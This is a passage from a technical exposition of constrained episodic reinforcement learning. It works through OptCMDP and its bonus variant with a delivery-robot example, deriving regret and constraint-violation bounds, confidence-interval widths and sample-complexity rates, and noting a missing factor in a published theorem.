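For the robot, the only uncertain transitions are those that follow the short route. Let x be the probability of a short trip that ends in a scrape and y the probability of one that does not, with a subscript u for urgent parcels and o for ordinary ones. The program reduces to

maximise 2(x_u + y_u) + (x_o + y_o), subject to

- x_u + x_o ≤ 0.25
- x_u + y_u ≤ 0.4 and x_o + y_o ≤ 0.6
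- 0.4(x_u + y_u) ≤ x_u ≤ 0.6(x_u + y_u), and the same for ordinary parcels,

with all four unknowns non-negative. At least 40% of short trips must end in a scrape, so the budget allows a total short-route probability of at most 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. Urgent parcels can take up at most 0.4 of that, and they earn one unit more than ordinary ones, so the reward is at most 0.4 + 0.625 = 1.025. The following solution reaches this bound:

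| Short trips with | Scraped | Intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent parcels | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| ordinary parcels | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.225 |
| all parcels | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Dividing the first column by the last gives a scrape probability of 0.4 for both kinds of parcel, the lowest the data allow. The policy sends every urgent parcel and 0.225/0.6 = 37.5% of ordinary ones by the short route. The predicted scrape rate is exactly 0.25 per episode, but short trips actually end in a scrape half the time, so the policy causes 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.3125. As Bura and colleagues stress, a policy that meets the budget in the optimistic model may exceed it in the true one. Scrapes don't affect the robot's reward, so the error changes only the scrape count, and the robot still earns the predicted 1.025, more than the 0.9 of the best policy that respects the budget.

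The overspending shrinks as the interval narrows. If the interval stays centred on the true value, the plans are as follows.

| Plausible scrape probabilities | Ordinary parcels sent by the short route | Promised reward | True expected scrapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 1.400 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 37.5% | 1.025 | 0.313 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 25.9% | 0.956 | 0.278 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 18.4% | 0.910 | 0.255 |
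| exactly 0.5 | 16.7% | 0.900 | 0.250 |

In the first row, the planner treats scrapes as avoidable and sends everything by the short route, which is also the quickest way to learn how often scrapes happen.

Optimism can also reduce the robot's reward. Suppose the robot knows the scrape probability but not the share of urgent parcels, which could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The program picks 50%, because urgent parcels are worth more. In that model, urgent parcels alone use up the budget, so the policy never sends an ordinary parcel by the short route, and its predicted reward is 1.0. But only 40% of parcels are actually urgent, so the robot causes 0.2 scrapes, which is within budget, and earns 0.8. It could have earned 0.1 more by sending some ordinary parcels by the short route.

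### Why the feasible set is convex

For a single model, the occupancy measures form a convex set. The extended program covers the union of these sets over all plausible models, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. This one is, because averaging two extended occupancy measures also averages their models in a suitable way. If z¹ comes from model p¹ and z² from model p², then the model behind their average is

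(q¹ · p¹ + q² · p²) / (q¹ + q²)

for each step, state and action. It is a weighted average of the two models, with more weight on the one whose plan visits that combination more often. An interval that contains p¹ and p² also contains everything between them, so the new model is plausible too.

In one of the two solutions that caused trouble at the start, urgent short trips have probability 0.4, and each ends in a scrape with probability 0.4. In the other, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. Averaging the two solutions' z's gives a probability of 0.25 for a trip and 0.11 for a trip that ends in a scrape. The scrape probability per trip is then 0.11/0.25 = 0.44, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The first attempt failed because it weighted the two models equally, although one plan makes four times as many trips as the other.

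The argument requires the intervals to restrict each combination of step, state and action separately, as Zuo and Stradi's proof also does. If the robot's owner thought a scrape was equally likely whatever the robot carries, they might want to require one σ for both kinds of parcel, but the feasible set would then no longer be convex. Take one plan that uses the short route only for urgent parcels, in a model with σ = 0.4, and another that uses it only for ordinary parcels, in a model with σ = 0.6. Each is consistent with a single σ, but their average has a scrape probability of 0.4 for urgent parcels and 0.6 for ordinary ones. The same problem arises when the dynamics are known to be the same at every step. The planner can still pool the data from both kinds of parcel, or from all steps, to get narrower intervals, as long as it lets the program choose a different value within them for each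 combination. This larger set of models still contains the true one, so the plan remains optimistic, though sometimes more optimistic than the data justify.

The same substitution works for confidence sets other than intervals. Neu and Pike-Burke use it for any set that bounds a distance D between p̃ and p̄, provided that D is jointly convex and scales with its arguments. Multiplying by q turns D(p̃, p̄) ≤ ε into D(z, p̄·q) ≤ ε·q, which is a convex condition on z and q. All norms qualify, and so do many statistical divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a general convex program instead of a linear one.

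### Why extended value iteration is not enough

Extended value iteration, the planner in UCRL2, also picks a policy and a plausible model together, and it does so without z. In an episodic task its update is

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ { r̃ₕ(s,a) + max over plausible p̃ of Σₛ' p̃(s'|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁(s') }.

*Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the method as ordinary value iteration in an enlarged problem, where each action combines an original action with a plausible reward and transition distribution. The method chooses the best plausible reward and transition distribution separately for each state and action, as does the cost-minimising version in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022). This works because a higher value at a later state can only raise the values of the states before it. Neu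 and Pike-Burke prove that, without constraints, the joint problem over policies and models has the same optimal value as a recursion of this kind that uses the estimated model and adds a bonus. The bonus is the most that a plausible change in the transition probabilities can add to the expected value of the next state.

With a budget, the ranking of next states by reward can conflict with the ranking by cost. For example, a different robot can wait or drive to a gate. Waiting earns nothing, and driving earns 1. The gate is open with probability g, and the data only place g between 0.4 and 0.6. Driving through an open gate earns 1 more but always scrapes the robot. The budget is 0.5 scrapes.

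Extended value iteration on the reward would set g = 0.6 and promise 1.6 for driving. On the cost, it would set g = 0.4 and predict 0.4 scrapes. Combining the two results suggests that the robot can always drive, earn 1.6 and stay well within budget. But no model allows this, because the extra reward and the scrape always come together. In the extended program, let d be the probability of driving and k the probability of driving and finding the gate open:

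maximise d + k, subject to k ≤ 0.5, 0.4d ≤ k ≤ 0.6d and 0 ≤ d ≤ 1.

The solution is d = 1 and k = 0.5, so g = 0.5 and the promised reward is 1.5. This value of g is in the middle of the interval. The inner step of extended value iteration could not find it because that step always sets g to one end of the interval.

One might accept the looser promise of 1.6, since it is still an upper bound on what any policy within the budget can earn. A planner could then use one model for rewards and another for costs. It would need two extended occupancy measures with the same policy, which means requiring

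z_r(s,a) / z_r(s) = z_c(s,a) / z_c(s)

for every step, state and action. Here z_r belongs to the reward model and z_c to the cost model, and we sum each over the arguments left out. Clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns, so this version is no longer a linear program. Zuo and Stradi do impose a policy on the program with a linear condition, but they fix the policy in advance. Using one model for both purposes thus gives a tighter promise and an easier problem.

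Once each cost has a fixed weight, reward minus weighted costs is a single quantity, so backward induction over models becomes possible again. Efroni and colleagues use this in one of their dual methods.

### How wide the intervals are

Efroni and colleagues use intervals with half-width

β = 2√( p̄(1 − p̄) · L / n ) + (14/3) · L / n, where L = ln(6SAHK/δ)

and n is the number of visits to the state-action pair at that step, or 1 if there have been none. These intervals come from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the variance in the sample itself. Rare transitions have small variance, so their intervals are narrow. For a transition that followed 1% of visits, the first term is only a fifth as wide as for one that followed half of them.

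The logarithm L appears because all the intervals must hold at once, for every step, state, action, next state and episode. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so each interval gets only a tiny share of δ. Shrinking that share widens an interval only slowly, but the total effect is noticeable. The robot has S = 5 states (depot, urgent, ordinary, scraped and intact), A = 2 actions and H = 3 steps. With K = 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, L is about 17.4. Getting an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 then takes about 3,150 short trips with one kind of parcel, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval of the same width for a single probability would need about 100.

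For mean rewards and costs, Efroni and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance. Each confidence interval has half-width √(L'/n), where L' = 2 ln(6SAH(I+1)K/δ). OptCMDP sets c̃ to the lower end of each cost interval and r̃ to the upper end of each reward interval. It doesn't need to search inside the intervals because occupancies are never negative, so switching from any other plausible costs and rewards to c̃ and r̃ keeps a plan feasible and cannot lower its value. Efroni and colleagues print their extended program with the plain symbols for the true costs, but the problem it is meant to solve uses the bounds.

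The robot's owner could also have modelled a scrape as a random cost of taking the short route. A cost interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would then give c̃ = 0.4 and the same plan. The lowest plausible cost is always the best choice, but no single transition distribution is best for all purposes, so the transition model needs more elaborate treatment.

Efroni and colleagues let the lower bounds on cost fall below zero, which can produce odd plans early on. With the numbers above, an untried action has c̃ ≈ −6, so a plan that uses it once can fit six more scrapes elsewhere into its budget. Rounding negative bounds up to zero would prevent this, and the bounds would still hold because true costs are never negative.

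Efroni and colleagues designed these estimates so that the best policy π⋆ satisfies the program's constraints in every episode and every policy looks at least as good as it is. Both properties hold whenever the true model, rewards and costs lie within their intervals. As in the problem without constraints, the planner can choose the true model, and under that model c̃ can only lower a policy's estimated cost and r̃ can only raise its estimated value. The program therefore has a solution, and the regret proof starts from the fact that its optimal value is at least the true optimum.

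### Limiting the total error instead

Rosenberg and Mansour use a different confidence set. For each state-action pair, they limit the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute errors over all next states:

Σₛ' |p̃(s'|s,a) − p̄(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε(s,a), with ε(s,a) = √( 2S · ln(SAHK/δ) / n ).

This too leads to a linear program, but it takes one more trick. Multiplying by Σ_y z(s,a,y) removes the ratio and leaves a sum of absolute values. Writing that sum directly as linear inequalities would take one for each pattern of signs, or 2 to the power S for every step, state and action. Rosenberg and Mansour instead introduce a helper variable e(s,a,s') for each term:

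- z(s,a,s') − p̄(s'|s,a) · Σ_y z(s,a,y) ≤ e(s,a,s')
- p̄(s'|s,a) · Σ_y z(s,a,y) − z(s,a,s') ≤ e(s,a,s')
- Σₛ' e(s,a,s') ≤ ε(s,a) · Σ_y z(s,a,y).

The first two lines make each helper variable at least as large as the error it stands for, and the third limits their sum. This roughly doubles the number of variables, but the program's size is still of order S²AH.

The two kinds of set differ most in how they treat unlikely next states. Suppose an action could lead to any of 100 states, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times without ever reaching one valuable state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the L1 limit is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. The planner can shift half of that, a probability of 0.05, onto the valuable state, even though a state with that probability would almost certainly have been reached in 10,000 tries. The Bernstein interval for that state has a half-width of only 1/10,000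 = 0.0001.

The Bernstein half-widths for all the next states also add up to at most about √(S/n), the same order as the L1 limit. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*, conclude that the separate intervals are strictly tighter than the L1 limit, apart from constants. They needed the tighter set for a problem with changing rewards, where the L1 set would have added a factor of the number of states to their regret bound. The constants can still matter in small problems. The robot's short route has only two possible outcomes, about equally likely, and the L1 limit can be narrower there if the planner counts only those two as next states.

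### One episode of OptCMDP

Before any data arrive, OptCMDP treats all next states as equally likely, with intervals wide enough to allow every model. It then repeats the following steps for each episode k:

1. Compute p̄ and the average observed reward and costs for every step, state and action from the first k − 1 episodes.
2. Compute the half-widths, and from them r̃, c̃ and the interval inequalities.
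3. Solve the extended linear program for z.
4. Read off the policy πₖ and run it for one episode, recording every state, action, reward and cost.

After each episode, the agent discards the optimistic model, which it used only to produce the policy. It then computes its next estimates entirely from data collected in the real environment.

Solving the program is the step that takes the most computation. With S = 100, A = 10 and H = 20, the linear program for a known model has SAH = 20,000 variables and about 2,000 constraints apart from non-negativity. The extended program has S²AH = 2 million variables and 4 million interval inequalities, each containing a sum over 100 next states. Zuo and Stradi shorten these inequalities by keeping q as an additional set of variables, so that each one involves only one entry of z and one of q. A designer who knows that each action can lead to at most N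 different states can also leave out the impossible transitions, which reduces the number of variables from S²AH to SNAH.

OptCMDP solves a program of this size before every episode. Rosenberg and Mansour update their confidence set only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, as UCRL2 does. The same schedule would suit OptCMDP, whose program changes only when the estimates do. The robot has 30 combinations of step, state and action, and each count can double at most about 13 times in 10,000 episodes, so OptCMDP would solve a few hundred programs instead of 10,000. But each program would be just as large, and Efroni and colleagues call the amount of computation the extended program requires an obvious shortcoming.

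## What OptCMDP guarantees while it learns

While the data still allowed a scrape probability as low as 0.4, the delivery robot's optimistic plan exceeded its budget by 0.0625 scrapes per episode. OptCMDP keeps making errors of this kind as long as its intervals are wide. The main theorem of Efroni and colleagues limits their total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the positive-part regret and the positive-part violation over K episodes are both at most of order

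S√(AH⁴K),

leaving out logarithms and terms that do not grow with K. The average loss and the average overspending per episode therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/√K. The proof compares what each plan predicts for its policy with what that policy achieves in the real environment.

### When all the intervals hold

The first step sets aside the unlucky cases. Three conditions have to hold in every episode:

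- Every true transition probability lies in its interval.
- Every true mean reward and cost lies in its interval.
- The agent has visited each combination of step, state and action about as often as its policies made likely. More exactly, the number of visits is at least half the sum of the probabilities with which earlier policies visited the combination, minus H·ln(3SAH/δ).

The third condition is needed because a policy may be likely to visit a state and still miss it by chance. If the robot's policies reached some combination with probability 0.1 in each of 10,000 episodes, the expected number of visits would be 1,000. With H = 3, S = 5, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the condition guarantees at least 477 actual visits.

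Each condition fails with probability at most δ/3, so all three hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Efroni and colleagues call this the good event, and everything that follows assumes it occurs.

### The best policy stays available

Let π⋆ be the best policy that respects the true budgets, and let V⋆ be its reward. On the good event, the program allows π⋆ to be paired with the true model, and the optimistic estimates can only lower the policy's planned costs and raise its planned reward. So π⋆ satisfies the constraints of every program that OptCMDP solves, which is the feasibility lemma.

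Because the program picks the plan with the highest planned reward, the optimism lemma follows too: the planned reward Ṽₖ(r) in episode k is at least V⋆. The planned cost Ṽₖ(cᵢ) is at most αᵢ, because the plan satisfies the program's budget constraint. Substituting these two facts gives

V⋆ − V(πₖ; r) ≤ Ṽₖ(r) − V(πₖ; r) and V(πₖ; cᵢ) − αᵢ ≤ V(πₖ; cᵢ) − Ṽₖ(cᵢ).

The left sides are the regret and the violation of episode k. Each is at most the absolute difference between a planned value of πₖ and the corresponding true value. Since that difference is never negative, it also bounds their positive parts. The argument treats every episode separately, so it doesn't rely on some episodes offsetting the regret or violation of others.

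The plan can underestimate the reward of its own policy, contrary to Efroni and colleagues' claim that it never underestimates that reward or overestimates the policy's cost. In the example of the robot that drives to a gate, the data allowed opening probabilities up to 0.6, but because of the budget, the program chose 0.5 and predicted a reward of 1.5. If the gate opens 60% of the time, the robot's actual reward is 1.6. The mistake is harmless because their next lemma bounds the absolute difference between the predicted and actual values.

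### The value-difference lemma

The planned and true values of a policy differ because the optimistic model and rewards differ from the true ones. The value-difference lemma, also called the simulation lemma, splits the total into one error for each step:

Ṽ − V = E[ Σₕ ( r̃ₕ(sₕ,aₕ) − rₕ(sₕ,aₕ) + Σₛ' (p̃ₕ(s'|sₕ,aₕ) − pₕ(s'|sₕ,aₕ)) · Ṽₕ₊₁(s') ) ].

Here Ṽₕ₊₁(s') is the plan's value for continuing from s', and the expectation is over runs of the policy in the real environment.

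To see why the lemma holds, let Wₕ be the expected reward of an episode whose first h − 1 steps take place in the real environment and whose remaining steps take place in the optimistic model. Then W₁ is the planned value Ṽ, and W_{H+1} is the true value V. The episodes behind Wₕ and Wₕ₊₁ differ only at step h, where the first uses r̃ and p̃ and the second uses r and p. Both continue in the optimistic model afterwards, so Wₕ − Wₕ₊₁ is the expected error at step h. Summing these differences from h = 1 to H gives W₁ − W_{H+1}, which is the left side of the lemma.

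The same formula works for costs. The delivery robot's plan takes the short route with total probability 0.625 and puts the chance of a scrape 0.1 too low. A scrape costs 1 and no scrape costs 0. By the lemma, the true cost exceeds the planned cost by 0.625 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.0625, the excess found earlier. The planned reward has no such error because the robot's later rewards are the same whether or not a scrape occurs.

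When the robot instead overestimated the share of urgent parcels, at 50% rather than 40%, the error did affect reward. Its plan earned 2 from an urgent parcel and nothing from an ordinary one, so the lemma gives a difference of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 between the predicted reward of 1.0 and the actual 0.8.

Because the expectation is over trajectories in the real environment, each estimation error counts in proportion to how often the agent visits the part of the environment where it occurs, and errors in parts the policy never visits contribute nothing.

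### Adding up the errors

The remaining steps are to bound the error at one visit and sum over all visits. Suppose the agent has tried an action n times in some state at some step. Up to constants and logarithms, the optimistic reward is off by at most 1/√n, and each transition probability p(s') is off by at most √(p(s')/n) + 1/n, because the true and optimistic probabilities lie in the same interval.

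The continuation values are at most of order H, so the transition errors change the predicted reward by at most H times their sum. If no action can lead to more than N different states, the square roots √p(s') add up to at most √N. They reach this limit when all N states are equally likely. The error at one visit is therefore at most of order

H√(N/n) + HS/n.

The second term adds up to an amount that grows only logarithmically with K. For the first, the sum of 1/√n over all KH visits is of order √(SAH²K), as in the problem without constraints. The third condition of the good event ensures that the same estimate holds for expected visits, which are what the value-difference lemma counts. Multiplying by H√N gives

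H√N · √(SAH²K) = √(S·N·A·H⁴·K).

N is at most S, so this is at most S√(AH⁴K).

The bound on each cost follows in the same way. Violation here means the largest total for any single constraint, so extra constraints only widen the cost intervals slightly, through the logarithm of I + 1.

### A factor that went missing

The theorem in the 2020 paper gives √(S·N·H⁴·K), without A. The factor is lost in the last line of the proof of Lemma 29. That line multiplies H√N by the sum of 1/√n, which is √(SAH²K) by Lemma 36, so the product should contain A. The line also drops a factor of S from a term that does not grow with K, giving SAH³ instead of the S²AH³ that follows from the paper's lemmas.

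Later papers restate the result with the factor A included. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* gives H²√(S²AK) for both regret and violation, which equals S√(AH⁴K). *Learning with Safety Constraints* also includes A when it converts the regret bound into a number of episodes. The printed version cannot be right in general, because every algorithm has regret of at least order √(SAH³K) on some problem. When A is larger than SH, this exceeds √(S²H⁴K), the largest value the printed formula can take.

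### How many episodes before the bound means anything

If S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, and every state is reachable from every other, the main term is 2,000√K. Regret is at most H = 10 per episode, so any algorithm's total regret is at most 10K. The theorem improves on this trivial limit only when 2,000√K is less than 10K, which means K must exceed 40,000.

This ignores constants and logarithms. In the paper's lemmas, the terms that do not grow with K come to about 413,000, which more than doubles the required number of episodes. The constants in the intervals matter far more. The true and optimistic probabilities can differ by two half-widths, which multiplies the main term by about 18 and the required number of episodes by more than 300.

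If transitions are sparse enough that each action can lead to only two states, the main term falls to about 894√K and the threshold falls from 40,000 to 8,000.

We can also infer little about any particular episode from a bound on the total. If the agent in this example runs for 100 million episodes, the theorem allows up to 20 million of them to exceed the budget by 1, a tenth of the highest possible cost, even if we ignore the constants, and we can't tell from the theorem which episodes these would be.

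### Over budget in every episode

These are worst-case numbers, and the delivery robot does better than they suggest, but it still overspends throughout. Suppose the only unknowns are the scrape probabilities for the two kinds of parcel, and OptCMDP uses the Bernstein intervals with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If the observed scrape frequencies stay at one half, the robot behaves as follows:

| Episode | Ordinary parcels sent by the short route | True expected scrapes |
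|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 81% | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 46% | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 35% | 0.30 |

For roughly the first 1,600 episodes, the intervals are so wide that the plan sends every parcel by the short route. By the end, the robot still exceeds its budget of 0.25 by about a fifth. The total violation is about 1,200 scrapes, about 70% of them in the first half of the run. The main term of the bound is about 4,000 for this task, before constants and logarithms.

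The robot's policy is over budget in each of these episodes. At first it sends every parcel by the short route, which causes 0.5 scrapes. Once the intervals are narrow enough to rule that out, the plan uses the whole budget, assuming the lowest scrape probability the data allow. The true probability is higher, so the policy still exceeds the budget. More data reduce the excess but don't eliminate it. As *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* notes, OptCMDP cannot avoid episodes that violate the constraint, which makes it unsuitable where a single violation could be serious. Staying within budget from the first episode requires pessimism about costs and a policy known in advance to be safe.

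The violation need not fall as steadily as it does here. In a larger environment, the program may switch late in learning to a part that the agent has hardly visited, where the intervals are still wide, and the violation can then jump. The theorem bounds the total violation, including such jumps, but doesn't predict when they will happen. An owner who can tolerate a fixed amount of extra wear may find this acceptable, since the violation is largest at the start and its average approaches zero.

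### The distance to the best possible rate

OptCMDP's bound is √(SH) times the lower bound √(SAH³K), or 10 times in the example with ten states and ten steps. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) credits this lower bound to Domingues and colleagues and notes that several algorithms for unconstrained problems attain it. The lower bound also applies under constraints, because an unconstrained problem is a CMDP in which every action has zero cost.

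A rough calculation shows where the lower bound comes from. Suppose that one of about SAH combinations of state, action and step raises the chance of earning a reward of order H by a small amount x, and that the agent can test only one combination per episode. Detecting a difference of x takes about 1/x² tests of each combination, or SAH/x² episodes in all. If K is about SAH/x², the agent misses the good combination most of the time and loses about xH per episode. The total loss is about xHK, which equals √(SAH³K) when x = √(SAH/K).

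OptCMDP's bound has an extra √H because the proof allows the continuation value to vary by H at every step. It has an extra √S because the proof measures the error of the whole transition distribution, although only the error's effect on the expected continuation value matters. If a function of the next state is fixed in advance and takes values between 0 and H, its average over n observations differs from its true mean by about H/√n, regardless of the number of states. But OptCMDP's continuation values depend on the same data as its transition estimates, so the proof has to allow for the function with the largest estimation error, which gives H√(S/n).

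Liu and colleagues explain how a sharper proof avoids this in unconstrained problems. Backward induction computes the values from step h + 1 onwards before it uses the transitions at step h. Once the visit counts are fixed, those values are independent of the transition estimates at step h, so the smaller error applies. A budget removes this independence because the policy at late steps depends on the expected cost of the early steps. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) attributes the extra √S in its own bound to the related fact that the optimal policy is no longer optimal from every state.

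The factor √S may therefore come from the method more than from the constraints. When small violations are allowed, Liu and colleagues match the unconstrained rate for finding one good policy by adding a weighted constraint term to the objective.

OptCMDP's bound also does not contain the Slater margin ρ, which measures the slack of a strictly feasible policy, so it holds even if the constraints leave no slack. This is possible only because the algorithm may violate the constraints by a total of order √K. According to *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), an algorithm that keeps total violation below that order on one problem must have regret of order √K/ρ on another.

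### Learning one good policy

A designer who trains in a simulator may not mind losses during training and only want to know how many episodes it takes to find a policy that is within ε of the best reward and exceeds no budget by more than ε. A regret bound gives this number if the agent plays K episodes and then returns a mixture that picks one of its K policies at random at the start of each new episode. The mixture's expected reward and costs are the averages over the K policies, so its errors are at most of order S√(AH⁴/K). This equals ε after about S²AH⁴/ε² episodes.

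*Learning with Safety Constraints* obtains smaller numbers by analysing the extended linear program directly. It assumes known rewards and costs, and transition probabilities that are the same at every step. Its first algorithm uses a generative model, a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action on request. It samples every pair equally often, builds intervals, solves the extended program once and returns the policy. For ε below (2/9)√(H/S), the total number of samples it needs is

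(256/ε²) · S²AH³ · log(12(I + 2)SAH/δ).

Without constraints, a planner with this much data could trust the estimated model, which always has an optimal policy, but once there is a budget, that model may have no feasible policy. For example, if every route scrapes the robot with probability 0.49 and the budget is 0.5, an estimate of 0.51 makes every route look infeasible. Searching over all plausible models prevents this as long as the true model is among them.

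The power of H is 3 because the proof uses how much the continuation value varies at each step. The total reward of an episode is at most H, so its variance is at most H², and this variance is the sum of the variances from the individual steps. The standard deviations of the H steps therefore sum to at most H√H, whereas bounding each one by H would give H². With n samples per pair, each estimate then causes an error of order √(SH³/n), and setting this equal to ε gives n of order SH³/ε².

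Adding constraints has little effect on the number of samples needed. The proof requires accurate values for one reward and I costs at once, so it divides the failure probability among I + 1 quantities, and I therefore appears only inside the logarithm. For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, going from one constraint to 100 increases the number by 28%. Even with one constraint, though, the number is about 32 billion when ε = 0.2.

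The second algorithm learns online and, like OptCMDP, solves the extended program before each episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policies come within ε of the best reward and exceed no budget by more than ε in all but about S²AH²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This improves on the converted regret bound by a factor of H². Part of the improvement comes from the easier setting, since OptCMDP has to learn a separate transition model for each step. The episodes that miss these targets can occur at any point during learning.

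The paper tests both algorithms on small grid worlds and averages over 25 runs. On grids of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 squares, the agent has to reach a goal with a limited number of moves to the right. On another 3 × 3 grid, it has to avoid a bad square entirely. Both algorithms reached the optimal reward. The online one did consistently better with fewer samples, probably because it collected most of its data on routes that good policies use, while the other sampled all parts of the grid equally.

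### Faster rates on a fixed problem

In all these results, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to reach error ε, so halving the error takes four times the data. This is a worst-case rate, and the worst case includes problems where the best policy is only slightly better than the alternatives. An algorithm can need fewer samples on a fixed problem where the best policy is clearly better.

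Without constraints, we can compare the finitely many deterministic policies, and the gap in reward between the best and the next best measures how easy the problem is. This measure fails for a CMDP. The robot's optimal policy sends one in six ordinary parcels by the short route, and policies that send slightly fewer can earn a reward arbitrarily close to the optimal one, so there is no gap.

Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, restore the gap by looking at the corners of the linear program's feasible region. Some corner is always optimal, and there are finitely many of them. In the delivery problem with a known model there are four:

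| Corner | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| No parcel by the short route | 0 |
| Only ordinary parcels, until the budget runs out | 0.5 |
| Only urgent parcels | 0.8 |
| All urgent parcels, then ordinary ones until the budget runs out | 0.9 |

The best corner's reward is 0.1 higher than the next best corner's. Jiang and Ye's parameter Δ measures how well the optimal corner is separated from the others. They show that about log²(1/ε)/(Δε) samples are enough, ignoring the dependence on the problem's other parameters.

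Their algorithm first identifies an optimal basis, which specifies the variables that may be positive and the constraints that hold with equality. For the robot, the basis says to take every urgent parcel by the short route, to split the ordinary ones, and to spend the whole budget. If σ is the scrape probability and o the probability of an ordinary parcel on the short route, these conditions reduce the linear program to one equation:

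σ(0.4 + o) = 0.25, so o = 0.25/σ − 0.4.

Knowing the basis is not enough to get the faster rate, because errors in the estimates of σ shrink only like 1/√n, and near σ = 0.5 an error of 0.01 in σ changes o by about 0.01. Jiang and Ye solve the equations again after each round of samples and adjust the right-hand side to the resources that remain. If earlier solutions used too much of the budget, later ones receive less. The final policy averages all the solutions, so their errors largely cancel. With a simulator this is harmless, because nobody acts on the intermediate solutions. An agent that acted on them would follow some over-budget policies and offset them with cautious ones, which signed totals allow.

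Earlier work on solving linear programs as data arrives often assumed a unique optimal solution. Jiang and Ye avoid this assumption by choosing one optimal basis and keeping it, even if several are equally good. Their main analysis covers discounted rewards and a generative model. A later version of the paper extends the 1/ε rate to fixed-length episodes, online learning and learning from recorded data.

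The new bound improves with respect to ε but grows much faster with the size of the problem. Without constraints and with discount factor γ, it is of order S⁴A/((1−γ)⁴Δε), times log²(1/ε), while the best worst-case bound is of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²). For S = 10, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, the new bound is smaller only for ε below about 0.00001, even before counting the logarithms. With constraints, the new bound also depends on how sensitive the solution of the equations is to errors in their coefficients.

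A sharper analysis of OptCMDP could not give the same rate for the delivery robot. Even after the optimal basis is obvious, OptCMDP uses the whole budget as if the scrape probability were the lowest plausible value, so it typically exceeds the budget in episode k by an amount of order 1/√k. The total violation therefore grows like √K, even though the gap between the corners is fairly large, at 0.1.

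## OptCMDP-bonus: a smaller program with exploration bonuses

Most of the variables in OptCMDP's program are there only so that the planner can choose a transition model. OptCMDP-bonus, the second algorithm that Efroni and colleagues propose, gives up this choice. It plans with the estimated model p̄ and allows for errors in p̄ by adding an exploration bonus to every estimated reward and subtracting it from every estimated cost. For action a in state s at step h, the bonus is

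bₕ(s,a) = β'ₕ(s,a) + H · Σₛ' βₕ(s,a,s'),

where β' is the half-width of the reward and cost intervals and β that of each transition interval. The planner then solves the linear program for a known model, with p̄ in place of p, r̄ + b in place of r and c̄ᵢ − b in place of cᵢ, where r̄ and c̄ᵢ are the observed averages. This program is smaller than OptCMDP's by a factor of about S.

### Why the plan is still optimistic

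The bonus has to cover whatever wrong transition probabilities can do to the rest of the episode. To check that it does, we apply the value-difference lemma with the two models exchanged. The expectation is now over runs in the estimated model, and the continuation values Vₕ₊₁ are the true ones:

V(π; r̄ + b, p̄) − V(π; r, p) = E[ Σₕ ( r̄ₕ + bₕ − rₕ + Σₛ' (p̄ₕ(s'|sₕ,aₕ) − pₕ(s'|sₕ,aₕ)) · Vₕ₊₁(s') ) ].

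True continuation values lie between 0 and H, so if all the intervals hold, the transition error can lower a term by at most H·Σβ, and the reward error by at most β'. The bonus is the sum of these two amounts, so no term is negative and the plan never underestimates a policy's reward. By the same argument with the signs reversed, it never overestimates a policy's cost. The best policy π⋆ therefore satisfies the program's budgets, and the planned reward is at least V⋆, as for OptCMDP.

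### When the bonus cancels the budget

The delivery robot example shows how large this bonus is. Suppose again that the scrape probability of the short route is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and nothing else is uncertain. The episode has H = 3 steps, and the two outcomes of a short trip, scraped and intact, each have an interval of half-width 0.1. The bonus is 3 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6, so the estimated scrape cost of a short trip is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

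With a negative cost, no number of short trips can exceed the budget, so the constraint has no effect. The robot sends every parcel by the short route and causes 0.5 scrapes per episode, twice the budget.

The bonus is six times larger than it needs to be. It multiplies the error by H = 3, although a scrape costs only 1. It also counts both intervals, although any probability taken from "scraped" goes to "intact", so the expected cost can change by at most 0.1. The budget therefore affects the plan only once the intervals are much narrower:

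| Half-width | Estimated cost of a short trip, OptCMDP | True scrapes, OptCMDP | Estimated cost of a short trip, OptCMDP-bonus | True scrapes, OptCMDP-bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.313 | −0.10 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.278 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.260 | 0.38 | 0.329 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.255 | 0.44 | 0.284 |

In the earlier run of 10,000 episodes, OptCMDP-bonus would send every parcel by the short route and exceed the budget by 2,500 scrapes, about twice OptCMDP's excess. In a longer run, the budget would not affect its plan until nearly 29,000 episodes had passed.

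### A larger constant

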